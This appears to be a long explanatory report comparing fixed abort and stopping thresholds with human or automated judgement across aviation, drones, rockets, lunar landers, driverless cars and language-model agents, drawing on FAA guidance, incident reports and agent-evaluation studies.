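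In *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the lower gate in simulators. They had 36 airline pilots land from 55 combinations of height, speed, position and rate of descent. The pilots had to land every time, even when they would normally have gone around, so the results show what happens after a decision to continue. A good landing meant touching down 1,000–2,000 feet along the runway, with the centreline between the main wheels, while sinking at no more than 6 feet per second.

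Deviations at a height of 500 or 300 feet made little practical difference, because pilots had time to correct them. Campbell and colleagues combined this experiment with two later ones and estimate that these deviations moved the landing point by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet sideways, while deviations at a height of 100 feet moved it by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet sideways.

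The criteria also differed in how well they predicted the landing. At the 300-foot gate, excess speed affected the position along the runway, the distance from the centreline and the force of the touchdown. Being off to one side affected only the position along the runway, and being too high affected only the force. The rate of descent had no detectable effect on any of the three, although it is one of the standard limits. The researchers therefore replaced it with a simpler requirement that the aircraft's terrain warning not sound.

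The findings on wind weaken the paper's case for using the same criteria in all weather. The paper concludes that wind and visibility had little effect compared with the state of the aircraft. But in the second experiment, which varied both, wind affected touchdown more than any other variable did, and 18 of the 24 pilots wanted the criteria to vary with conditions.

In the third experiment, 24 pilots tried the new criteria on approaches that the simulator usually disturbed below 500 feet. They went around on 54% of runs, far above the rate in service, but they were expecting trouble, had been told to go around if they failed the check, and had no passengers or schedule to consider. Some of those who landed in the Boeing 737 simulator were one or two knots over the speed limit, and their landings were indistinguishable from stable ones, so a strict limit would have caused false aborts.

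Afterwards, 14 pilots found the proposed criteria acceptable and 10 did not. Half would have changed the 300-foot gate, and several of the critics thought it too low. The most commonly requested extra check was that the engines be running above idle, so the researchers added it to their final proposal.

These experiments support a lower gate for crews who know they have a problem. In the first two, the experimenters told pilots about each deviation before the run, but a real crew has to notice it. The pilots also flew by hand throughout, so the results provide little evidence about correcting an approach with the automation engaged.

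The experiments also give a reason not to leave the decision entirely to pilots. Pilots rated the risk of each landing from 0 to 20, and one averaged 1.3 while another averaged 15. The landings varied much less from pilot to pilot. Two crews relying on their own sense of danger could therefore make opposite decisions from the same position, even if both would land equally well.

### Plan continuation bias

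Continuing may be a reasonable decision if the crew has weighed the risks. But a crew with plan continuation bias, which the ATSB suspected at Norfolk Island, gives too little weight to evidence against its plan. The bias is especially dangerous near the end of a flight, when the goal is close and the crew is busy. If conditions worsen gradually, no single change may seem large enough to make the crew reconsider.

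Accident records provide the most commonly cited evidence. A Flight Safety Foundation task force examined 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. As Blajev and Curtis report, it identified "press-on-itis", or continuing when conditions suggested stopping, in 42% of them. Crews began a go-around in only 17%.

These percentages don't establish a bias. If crews continue 97% of unstable approaches, most accidents after unstable approaches will involve a crew that continued, even if continuing was usually reasonable. Even the 17% is well above the 3% of all unstable approaches that crews don't continue, although the two groups aren't directly comparable. Investigators also know how each flight ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did to the crew.

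The pilots' regret is better evidence. On average, they agreed that they should not have made the decision they did, even though most reported a normal landing and so had no bad outcome to regret. This fits the shift in judgement that makes a hiker want to continue when the summit is close. But pilots answering a safety survey may report regret because they think they should feel it. A stronger study would present the same conditions to crews already committed to landing and to crews with no plan yet, and compare their choices.

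Experience can strengthen the habit even without an initial bias. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that each safe landing reinforces the belief that the risk is manageable. Suppose one in 10,000 continued unstable approaches ends in an accident, and a pilot continues 200 of them during a career. About 98% of such pilots will never have an accident from one, so the rule will seem unnecessary to them based on their own experience. Only an airline that pools the records of many pilots can see the risk.

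### Take-off decision speed

*V1*, the take-off decision speed, is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still remain on the runway. If a serious fault occurs below V1, they should abort the take-off. Above V1, they should continue, even with a failed engine, unless they believe the aircraft can't fly.

Crews obtain a new V1 for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. In a simplified version, the aircraft accelerates at *a*, brakes at *b* and has a runway of length *L*. The distance used to reach speed *v* and then stop has to fit:

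*v*² / (2*a*) + *v*² / (2*b*) = *L*

With *a* = 2 metres per second squared, *b* = 3 and *L* = 2,500 metres, V1 is about 151 knots. If a wet surface reduces *b* to 2, V1 falls to about 137 knots. The real calculation also allows for reaction time, and V1 has to be high enough for the aircraft to complete the take-off after losing an engine. If no speed allows the aircraft both to stop on the runway and to complete the take-off after losing an engine, it is too heavy for that runway.

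Breaking this rule is far more likely to have immediate consequences than continuing an unstable approach. In the dry-runway example, a pilot who keeps accelerating for two seconds after V1 and then brakes will run off the end at about 77 knots. The crew also has less chance to convince themselves that their case is different, because they set the speed before take-off and have only moments to apply it. At many airlines the captain takes a hand off the thrust levers at V1, which makes a late attempt to stop less likely.

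Crews sometimes break the rule. The FAA's training material on take-off safety reports that more than half of the overruns after rejected take-offs began with a decision to stop above V1. Late stops are the ones most likely to cause overruns, so this figure doesn't show that crews usually disobey. A compliance rate would also have to count the crews who had a fault after V1 and correctly continued, and most of them don't appear in accident records.

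### Final reserve fuel

*Final reserve fuel* is the last part of the fuel that a crew plans to have left after landing. For a jet, it is enough to circle for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet. International Civil Aviation Organization rules require a crew to declare an emergency by calling "Mayday fuel" as soon as they calculate that they will land with less than this at the nearest suitable airport. Calling before they start using the reserve gives controllers more time to help.

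This threshold requires the crew to make a radio call rather than abandon a landing. The call gives the aircraft priority and usually helps the crew land soon, which they already want to do. Its main drawbacks are that it disrupts other flights and that the crew will have to answer questions afterwards. Making the call is therefore easier than going around, although a crew may still delay it out of embarrassment or the hope that they won't need it.

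The best-known failure predates the rule's current wording. In January 1990, the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told controllers near New York that they were running out of fuel but never declared an emergency. The aircraft's engines stopped and it crashed, killing 73 people. In July 2012, three Ryanair crews diverted from Madrid to Valencia because of storms, declared fuel emergencies and landed safely.

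Such cases can't provide a compliance rate either. A crew that lands on its final reserve without declaring an emergency may appear only in the airline's fuel records. To measure compliance, an investigator would have to compare those records with emergency calls, including for flights where nothing went wrong.

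## How have fixed abort rules worked in drones, rockets, landers and driverless cars?

Pilots can continue an unstable approach because nothing on the aircraft stops them. A drone autopilot set to return at 30% charge does so every time unless a person intervenes. This prevents the rule from being ignored, but the machine will just as reliably act on a wrong reading or carry out a dangerous fallback.

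### Drone battery failsafes

Two widely used open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, have a battery *failsafe*, an automatic response to a low battery. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, the response begins when the voltage stays below a chosen level for more than 10 seconds, or when the estimated remaining capacity falls below a chosen reserve. ArduPilot suggests a reserve of about 20%, or 1,000 milliampere-hours for a 5,000 milliampere-hour battery.

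The 10-second delay prevents some false aborts. A battery's voltage sags while the motors draw a heavy current, as in a fast climb, and recovers afterwards. Without the delay, a brief climb could send a drone home with plenty of charge left. The owner can also set ArduPilot to correct the voltage reading for this sag.

The owner chooses the fallback action, and ArduPilot recommends returning to the launch point. If the drone's position estimate isn't good enough for it to return, it lands. The owner can also set a second, lower level at which the drone lands wherever it is. PX4 has a similar arrangement with three levels. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends a setting in which the drone warns its user at the highest level, returns at the middle one and lands at the lowest.

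PX4 and ArduPilot both let the user override a failsafe. Before most failsafe actions, a PX4 drone hovers or circles for a few seconds by default, so that the user can notice what is happening and switch to another flight mode. An ArduPilot user can also take back control by switching modes, but the battery failsafe won't then trigger again unless its second level has been set. A user who cancels a low-battery return may therefore have no battery failsafe left.

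A fixed percentage does not account for how far the drone is from home. Suppose a battery lasts 30 minutes, and the drone returns at 30% charge and lands at 10%. It turns back with nine minutes of charge but has to land after six. PX4 also offers a *distance-aware return*, which starts when the estimated remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home plus a safety margin. The table compares the two rules, using a five-minute margin.

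| Flight time home | Result of returning at 30% | Charge at which the distance-aware return starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Home with 6 minutes of charge | 27% |
| 6 minutes | Home just as it reaches 10% | 37% |
| 8 minutes | Lands 2 minutes short of home | 43% |
| 12 minutes | Lands 6 minutes short of home | 57% |

The distance-aware return always gets this drone home with five minutes of charge left. This margin has to exceed three minutes, which is the charge left when the drone reaches its 10% landing level. With a two-minute margin, the drone would reach that level one minute from home and land there, even if every estimate was correct. PX4's recommended setting combines the fixed levels with the distance-aware return, so the drone turns back at whichever comes first.

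The estimate requires more information than a percentage does. PX4 calculates how long the drone will take to get home along the planned return path, including the climb, descent and landing. For ordinary batteries, it calculates the remaining flight time from the charge, the battery's capacity and the average current. If the owner hasn't entered the capacity, which is unset by default, the distance-aware return never starts, and PX4 doesn't warn that this function is inactive. The same happens when the drone has no valid position. The fixed levels still work, but if the owner relied on the estimate to allow a longer flight, the drone may land before it gets home.

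Other mistakes in the settings can make a failsafe trigger too early or too late to help. ArduPilot's default threshold of 10.5 volts suits a battery with three lithium cells. A six-cell battery would be nearly empty long before its voltage fell that low, so the check would not protect the drone. The capacity setting is the charge to keep in reserve, but it is easy to misread as the charge the drone may use. If an owner makes that mistake and enters 4,000 milliampere-hours for a 5,000 milliampere-hour battery, the drone will turn back after using a fifth of its charge. The drone manufacturer DeltaQuad recommends in its *Low Battery Failsafe Trigger* that customers leave the settings unchanged.

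Commercial operators can rely less on any single program. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, had its aircraft return at 30% charge and land in place at 11%. A separate onboard application started the return, and PX4's failsafes took over if that application lost contact with the flight controller. The gap between the two thresholds limits how far the drone can go, because it leaves 19% of a full charge for the journey home, which would be just under six minutes on a 30-minute battery.

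A pilot who knows the wind and the distance could sometimes choose a better moment to turn back than a fixed 30% threshold allows. The distance-aware return can also account for both, if the drone's measured performance reflects the wind. The pilot's advantage is greatest when the drone's information is wrong, such as when the pilot can see that the launch point is no longer safe for landing.

### Where a rocket's limits come from

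A rocket that goes off course can threaten people hundreds of miles away, so its fallback action is often to destroy itself. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one way for launch companies to decide when that should happen. The rules exist to protect the public, so a company may have to destroy a rocket that might still have completed its mission.

The monitored quantity is usually the *instantaneous impact point*, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. It moves much faster than the rocket's shadow and can cross a coastline while the rocket is still far out at sea. Some limits apply instead to quantities such as altitude, direction or flight path angle.

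To place a limit, the FAA has the company work through several calculations before launch:

1. Simulate the paths on which the rocket could still achieve at least one of its objectives, and discard any that would expose the public to too much risk.
2. Simulate faults that turn the rocket away from those paths as fast as is physically possible.
3. Calculate where the debris would land if the rocket broke up at each moment of each turn.
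4. Find the last moment at which the debris would still miss people outside the company's control.
5. Draw the limit between the useful paths and those last safe moments, allowing for the delay before an abort takes effect.

The third step requires a *debris footprint*, a region that contains every piece of hazardous debris with at least 97% confidence. This is much stricter than requiring each piece to have a 97% chance of landing in the region. Under that looser requirement, if 100 pieces scattered independently, all of them would land inside only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

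For pieces that scatter in a circular bell curve, the radius of the stricter region, measured in standard deviations, is

*n* = √[−2 ln(1 − *C*^(1/*N*))],

where *C* is the required confidence and *N* is the number of pieces. At 97% confidence, a single piece needs a radius of 2.6 standard deviations and 100 pieces need 4.0. The footprint grows slowly because pieces rarely land so far from the centre. The company then adds a border around it, since a fragment can bounce and an explosion can injure people beyond the point of impact.

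The useful paths in the first step include some besides the planned one. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket lifted off in the wrong direction because of an error in its software inputs. The FAA argues that a rocket like this may be in perfect working order, so it should be allowed to continue if its new path is safe enough for the public. A limit drawn tightly around the planned path would cause a false abort.

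A company must also decide what happens when tracking data disappears, since the rocket may be flying normally with a broken antenna or may have lost its data because it is tumbling. The FAA's rules use a countdown that starts when all the data is lost, and the rocket aborts if the data hasn't returned by the end. The company sets the countdown's length beforehand, based on how soon a rocket in that position could reach a limit, while allowing enough time for ordinary interruptions. A rocket already outside its useful paths aborts immediately, without a countdown.

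PX4's distance-aware return never starts if its estimate is missing, whereas this rule acts on a missing reading. Which response is better depends on what the machine would otherwise do. A drone that lost its estimate for a moment might return needlessly, but a rocket with no data could be seconds from endangering a city.

### Letting a healthy rocket pass

Many useful flights cross land on their way to orbit, so a limit that no rocket may cross would rule them out. The FAA uses a *conditional limit*, which a rocket may cross only if its critical measurements are within ranges the company set before launch. Rocket engineers used to call this a gate.

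The measurements might include tank pressure, engine pressure, acceleration and rotation. The acceptable ranges should cover normal variation and typically extend 20% further to allow for uncertainty. Before the last conditional limit on the way to orbit, an important check is whether the rocket can reach an orbit whose lowest point is above 70 nautical miles. If it can't, it must abort while its debris can still fall in the sea.

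In the FAA's example of a flight towards South America, the last moment at which debris would miss land is 230 seconds after launch. The abort takes two seconds to work, so the conditional limit should be set at 228 seconds. If a person had to decide, the delay would be longer and less certain, so the company would have to set the limit earlier.

Once a rocket is over land, aborting may be the wrong response to a fault. Suppose a rocket breaking up above an island would cause 0.02 casualties on average. If a faulty rocket has a 10% chance of breaking up before it clears the island, letting it continue would cause an average of only 0.002. FAA rules forbid limits that make an abort more dangerous to the public than continued flight. On launches from Florida, safety teams have therefore typically surrounded Bermuda with a conditional limit. A rocket that is already faulty aborts before crossing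 the limit, but no rocket aborts once inside it.

For the same reason, launch companies usually switch off the abort system shortly before orbit. The FAA allows this when aborting would no longer materially reduce the danger and the rocket has no especially risky steps left, such as an engine ignition. A reduction of less than half doesn't count as material, because calculations of who might be hit are too uncertain to detect such a difference. Take-off decision speed and the abort policies of Sun and colleagues also set a point after which a fault is no longer a reason to stop.

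The timing of the abort can also matter. If a rocket has lost all thrust and is falling, blowing it up at high altitude spreads the debris over a wider area, so the FAA considers it usually better to wait until the rocket is low. If the abort only vents the fuel, there is no reason to wait.

The FAA gives human judgement a small role by allowing a rule that lets safety officers abort a rocket that is "obviously erratic". It values this rule for failures that nobody foresaw, but does not let companies rely on it for foreseeable ones, because two officers may disagree about what is obvious. It considers quantitative rules far more reliable for both protecting the public and completing missions. The FAA bases this guidance on experience at launch sites and doesn't support it with a comparison of human and automatic decisions. But the argument for quantitative rules is strong for rockets, because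 a safety officer may have only seconds to decide, and the company can calculate the consequences of most failures months before launch.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A drone's autopilot may be too complex to trust, for example because it uses a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Engineers can still use it if a simpler system monitors it and takes over before anything dangerous happens, an approach called *run-time assurance*. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the draft second edition of an aviation industry standard for this approach and traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues.

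In this design, the complex program normally flies the aircraft. A *safety monitor* compares the aircraft's behaviour, and optionally the program's commands, with a trigger threshold. When the aircraft crosses it, a switch gives control to a *recovery function*, such as a basic autopilot that levels the wings or a system that ends the flight. The recovery function may fly less efficiently than the complex program, but engineers must be able to verify it, the monitor and the switch to the standard the task requires.

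The threshold has to leave enough room for the recovery function to work. Consider a drone that must not cross a boundary. If it flies towards the boundary at speed *v*, takes *τ* seconds to react and brakes at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*).

A drone flying at 12 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, needs 30 metres to stop: 6 during the delay and 24 while braking. If a tailwind raises its speed to 15 metres per second, it needs 45 metres. A trigger fixed at 30 metres from the boundary would then switch controllers as designed, but the drone would still cross the boundary.

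PX4's ordinary boundary, or geofence, triggers only after the drone has crossed it. The development version of PX4 adds an inner boundary for cases where the outer one must not be crossed. PX4 recommends placing the inner boundary at least the drone's nominal stopping distance inside the outer one, with extra room for wind, delays and errors in the position estimate. The drone can then hover or return when it reaches the inner boundary, and stop its motors at the outer one only if that fails.

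A monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If the complex program keeps steering towards the boundary and regains control as soon as the drone is safe, it and the recovery function may alternate many times a minute, a problem known as *chattering*. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the solution to the designer. The battery failsafes avoid chattering by not reversing themselves. PX4 doesn't cancel a distance-aware return even if the estimate improves on the way home, and ArduPilot doesn't reset a battery failsafe until the autopilot restarts.

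The standard's most useful test is *coverage*. In every situation where the complex program may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the program from operating in that situation. A drone with a reliable monitor would still fail this test over a crowded city if it had nowhere safe to land.

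Fixed abort rules cover only the situations their designers listed. The German Aerospace Center's experimental cargo aircraft ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which protects populated places as long as the ground inside the area is empty. If a festival is held in a field inside that area, the same monitor and fallback may become dangerous.

### The lander that rejected a correct altitude

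An automatic system may also check sensor readings before acting on them, and this check can be wrong. The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander's software compared the measured altitude with its own estimate and rejected the measurement if the gap was too large. ispace (2023) said it added this filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed.

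On the way to its landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The newsletter Moon Monday confirms that this reading, from a laser rangefinder, was correct. The software treated the jump as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

The lander later estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 kilometres up. It had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and kept descending at that speed until its propellant ran out and it fell. Descending 5 kilometres at 1 metre per second would have taken 83 minutes. Falling that distance in lunar gravity takes about 79 seconds and ends at around 127 metres per second.

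This filter had the same parts as other stopping thresholds, but it abandoned a sensor rather than the mission. It monitored the gap between the sensor's altitude and the lander's own estimate, and its fallback was to continue on the estimate alone. That is reasonable during a brief fault but dangerous if it lasts for the rest of the landing, because nothing is left to correct the estimate.

A person shown both altitudes and a map would probably have done better, since the jump matched the shape of the ground. There was more evidence of the error near the end, when the lander's estimated altitude put it at the surface but it hadn't touched anything. Controllers on Earth could have received that information in little more than a second, but they would also have needed a way to restore the sensor and enough propellant to finish the descent.

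A better rule could have used the same evidence, by comparing the jump with a terrain map or accepting the sensor again after several consistent readings. The lander needed a filter designed for the ground beneath it more than it needed open-ended judgement. ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. In run-time assurance terms, the company changed where the system would operate without properly rechecking coverage.

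More propellant would only have postponed the crash at that rate of descent. A propellant threshold alone would not have saved the lander either, because a lander close to the surface has no safe place to wait. It would have needed a fallback that corrected the altitude.

### The car that pulled over after a collision

A driverless car seems to have an easier fallback because it can stop. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

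Cruise described the cause in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator the following month. After a collision, the car's software was designed to keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. The software classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The recall covered 950 cars, and Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash.

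Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The car's rule made pulling over the default, though it was safe only if nobody was under or beside the car. To establish that, the car had to detect what it had hit and where that person or object was now.

The choice between pulling over and staying still can be weighed in the same way as an abort. If driving over or dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over is worthwhile only when the chance that someone is in danger is below 1 in 10,000. A system that has just hit something it can't identify can rarely put the chance that low, so it should stay still until it has better evidence.

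A human driver would plausibly have done better here. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Letting the car's software use its judgement would not necessarily have helped, because it would have relied on the same mistaken classification. A simpler fixed rule, keeping the car stopped after any collision that might involve a person, would have prevented the dragging without requiring better judgement.

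Under that rule, cars would stay in traffic after some harmless collisions until someone inspected or moved them. The delay might be short for one car with an attentive remote operator, but it can be much longer when many cars stop at once.

### A fleet that asked for help all at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also send a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses, which contributed to congestion.

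In this case the sensors were right, and a single car could have waited without causing harm. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and found that they worked in smaller outages. They failed this time because the same problem made the whole fleet uncertain, and all the cars relied on the same limited group of people to respond.

A queue of this kind can grow quickly. If 20 people each answered two requests a minute, they could answer 40 in total. At ten requests a minute, nearly every car would get an immediate answer. If an outage raised the rate to 60, the queue would grow by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take 15 minutes to reach a person. Stopped cars may also block others, which then need help too.

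The same calculation shows that a small change in the rule can have a large effect, because reducing the requests by a third, from 60 to 40 a minute, would stop the queue from growing. Waymo chose this kind of remedy when it announced that it would give its cars more information about regional outages, so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic signals more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency services.

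A human driver would usually have crossed without asking anyone, which would probably have kept traffic moving better. Waymo's remedy lets its cars decide more for themselves. But the confirmations were meant to catch mistakes, and cars that request them less often may make more mistakes at dark intersections. Waymo reported how many signals its cars crossed, but not how many requests they sent, how many long waits occurred or how many mistakes a person corrected. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much safety the requests provided.

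Waymo's other important decision was to pause service across the whole fleet. It did this while city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, telling its cars to pull over and park and then bringing them back to its depots in waves. A planner could make that decision in advance too, by setting a limit on the number of waiting requests or the time each one takes. Such a limit would pause the service before the queue became unmanageable, though some pauses would prove unnecessary.

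Drones can face the same problem with battery charge. Suppose 20 delivery drones share a landing pad, each landing takes a minute, and worsening wind makes them all turn back and arrive at once. The last one waits 19 minutes. A five-minute reserve, ample for one drone with a free pad, is enough for only the first six. The operator would need more pads, staggered thresholds or permission to land elsewhere.

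### What counts as a safe stop?

Driverless-car engineers call the result of a successful fallback a *minimal risk condition*. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition sets no minimum level of safety, so a car stopped in a parking space and a car stopped in a busy lane could both qualify.

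In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the San Francisco outage shows why the definition needs a minimum standard, which he had been urging for four years. He also thought the term might soon change to *mitigated risk condition*, which he considered unfortunate. The new name would imply a weaker requirement, since mitigating a risk can mean reducing it only slightly.

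The definition of a minimal risk condition affects how a car is classified. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith considers a car level 4 if it continues safely or reaches such a condition while waiting for remote help. If it merely pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better description. That would matter to regulators, because a level 3 car depends on a person who can take over, and a driverless taxi has no such driver. Several US states also require driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, so a vague definition weakens that requirement.

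Waymo's account and Smith's criticism are compatible. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, and accepts that its own delays added to it. Smith argues that a car should have a safe way to wait even when nobody answers. Writing before Waymo had explained the backlog, he suggested that the outage might have cut the cars' communications, that the cars might have rejected every suggestion from the remote staff, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation fits the last of these best, although it does not show whether the queue was badly managed or just too long.

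Smith also noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other. Answering requests in the order they arrive can waste time in that case, because a car at the back of a jam can't use its answer until the one in front has moved. He suggests the problem is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent. He and the legal scholar Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars that obstruct the road. They say these plans should involve local officials as well as companies.

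A floor would be difficult to write. Requiring every car to leave the traffic lane would rule out the stops that Smith criticises, but it would also favour the manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian in the Cruise collision. Requiring every car to stay still when uncertain would permit the traffic jam. A workable floor would have to depend on what information the car has about the people around it and on how many other cars are about to do the same thing.

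## Can language-model agents tell when to stop?

A drone can compare its remaining charge with the charge it needs to get home. A language-model agent's harness can count the tokens used so far, but nobody can calculate how many more a half-finished task will take. The agent seems well placed to estimate how many, because it has seen all the work so far. If its estimates were good, it could abandon hopeless tasks long before reaching a fixed limit.

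### Asking for an estimate at every step

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models make such estimates: GPT-5.2 Instant from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. Each model worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, with a budget of 2,500 tokens
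- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, with up to 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics business based on real sales data, with limits on time, storage and spending

The researchers recorded each run without enforcing the budget, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. After every turn except the last, they told the model what it had used so far and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range, such as 600 to 900 tokens, or answer "impossible" if it predicted that it could no longer finish within the budget. Since the run was already over, the researchers could compare each answer with what happened. They asked afterward rather than during the live run because answering uses tokens, which would have changed the usage the model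 was estimating.

The Warehouse environment has no natural point of failure, so the researchers chose a cash target and resource limits for each run after recording it. Half the runs met these conditions. Because the agent wasn't working towards that target, Warehouse tests a model's ability to judge a run from its record more than its ability to decide when to give up.

### Optimistic estimates and late alarms

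In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. The ranges they gave were also unreliable. On successful runs, Gemini's ranges in Warehouse did best, containing the true figure 50% of the time, while Qwen's ranges in Search-R1 never contained it.

The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. If a model detects failure 2,000 tokens into a 2,500-token run, stopping then saves at most 500 tokens.

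The estimates changed as a run went on, but they didn't always improve. Lin and colleagues scored each model on how well it told feasible tasks from impossible ones. In Sokoban, Gemini scored 40% on its first estimates alone and 62% on all of them together. By the same comparison, Qwen's score in SWE-bench fell from 48% to 35%.

Models that were good at a task were not always good at estimating its cost. In Search-R1, Opus answered 76% of questions correctly and Sonnet 71%, but Sonnet's estimated ranges contained the true cost 37% of the time and Opus's only 23%. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, although they give that figure for more than one measure of estimation. In their published results, the correlation between success rates and accurate ranges is about 0.44, excluding Warehouse, which has no success rate. It is close to zero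 if Qwen, which was usually among the weakest at both, is also excluded. An owner therefore can't assume that the agent with the best success rate will also be the best at deciding when to stop.

These results may understate what the models can do. GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning, the other models ran on low reasoning settings, and no reply could exceed 800 tokens.

### Stopping on the agent's own verdict

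Lin and colleagues used the replays to calculate what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible". This policy would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Failed runs stopped, without Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
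| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 (58%) | 60 of 151 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 (56%) | 65 of 157 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 (55%) | 37 of 119 (31%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 (46%) | 78 of 242 (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 (37%) | 17 of 105 (16%) |

A false continue is a failed run that the policy didn't stop. Outside Warehouse, every model would have let most of its failed runs continue to the end. In Search-R1, GPT-5.2, Sonnet and Gemini flagged none of their failed runs, partly because their runs lasted only two to four turns on average, which left little time for an alarm.

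Warehouse accounted for 545 of the 562 false aborts (wrong "impossible" verdicts). In SWE-bench, no model gave up on a run that went on to succeed.

The paper reports false-abort rates of 2.2% to 6.6%, but these are probably too low. They are meant to show how often a model wrongly gave up during successful runs, but the totals seem to include predictions from failed runs. Qwen, for example, solved only 7% of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, or about nine, but its rate there is based on 1,038 predictions. In Warehouse, GPT-5.2 wrongly gave up in 176 of 1,279 predictions, which the paper reports as 13.8%. Only half of those cases were feasible, so the rate among feasible cases was about 28%.

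A false-alarm rate per prediction also understates the risk to a long run, because a single false alarm ends the run. Suppose a model wrongly gave up at 2% of checks and its mistakes were independent. Among runs that would otherwise succeed, it would abort 18% of those with ten checks and 64% of those with fifty. Real mistakes probably cluster in a few runs, so fewer runs would be aborted. An owner could reduce false alarms by requiring two "impossible" verdicts in a row, but that would further delay alarms that already come late.

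Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 100 runs cost £1 each and 40 of them fail. Cutting the cost of the failed runs by 64% saves £25.60. If the policy also loses 4.2 successes, it pays only when a finished task is worth less than about £6. The true break-even value would be lower, because the reported savings leave out the cost of asking for an estimate at every turn.

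Lin and colleagues did not compare this policy with a fixed token limit. Their results show that an agent's verdict contains useful information about failure, but not that an owner would do better relying on it than on such a limit.

### Is this sunk-cost bias?

People often keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*, and economists call a similar tendency the sunk-cost fallacy. Pilots with plan continuation bias and agents that carry on with a doomed task behave similarly. Language models could have learned this behavior from text written by people.

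In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would keep investing in a failing choice. They used a classic experiment in which a manager invests in one of two divisions, learns how it performed, and then divides more money between them. Human participants invested most in the division they had chosen when it had done badly and they were responsible for the choice. The model instead gave its chosen division less when it had done badly, an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million, compared with $14.41 million when it had done well. In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never supported a vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division.

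The model behaved differently in two other set-ups. It escalated in 99.2% of trials when two copies of it discussed the decision as equals, and in 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. These figures need checking, because the paper also reports that the average share of money that went to one of the divisions was 46% in one group, 99% in the other and 49% overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so those averages can't all be right.

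In the last set-up, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years and was now facing a divorce, a child's college fees and the possible loss of his job. It gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, which gave him a selfish reason to support it regardless of past spending. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with trials that left out the executive's history, so they can't show how much of the result was due to past investment.

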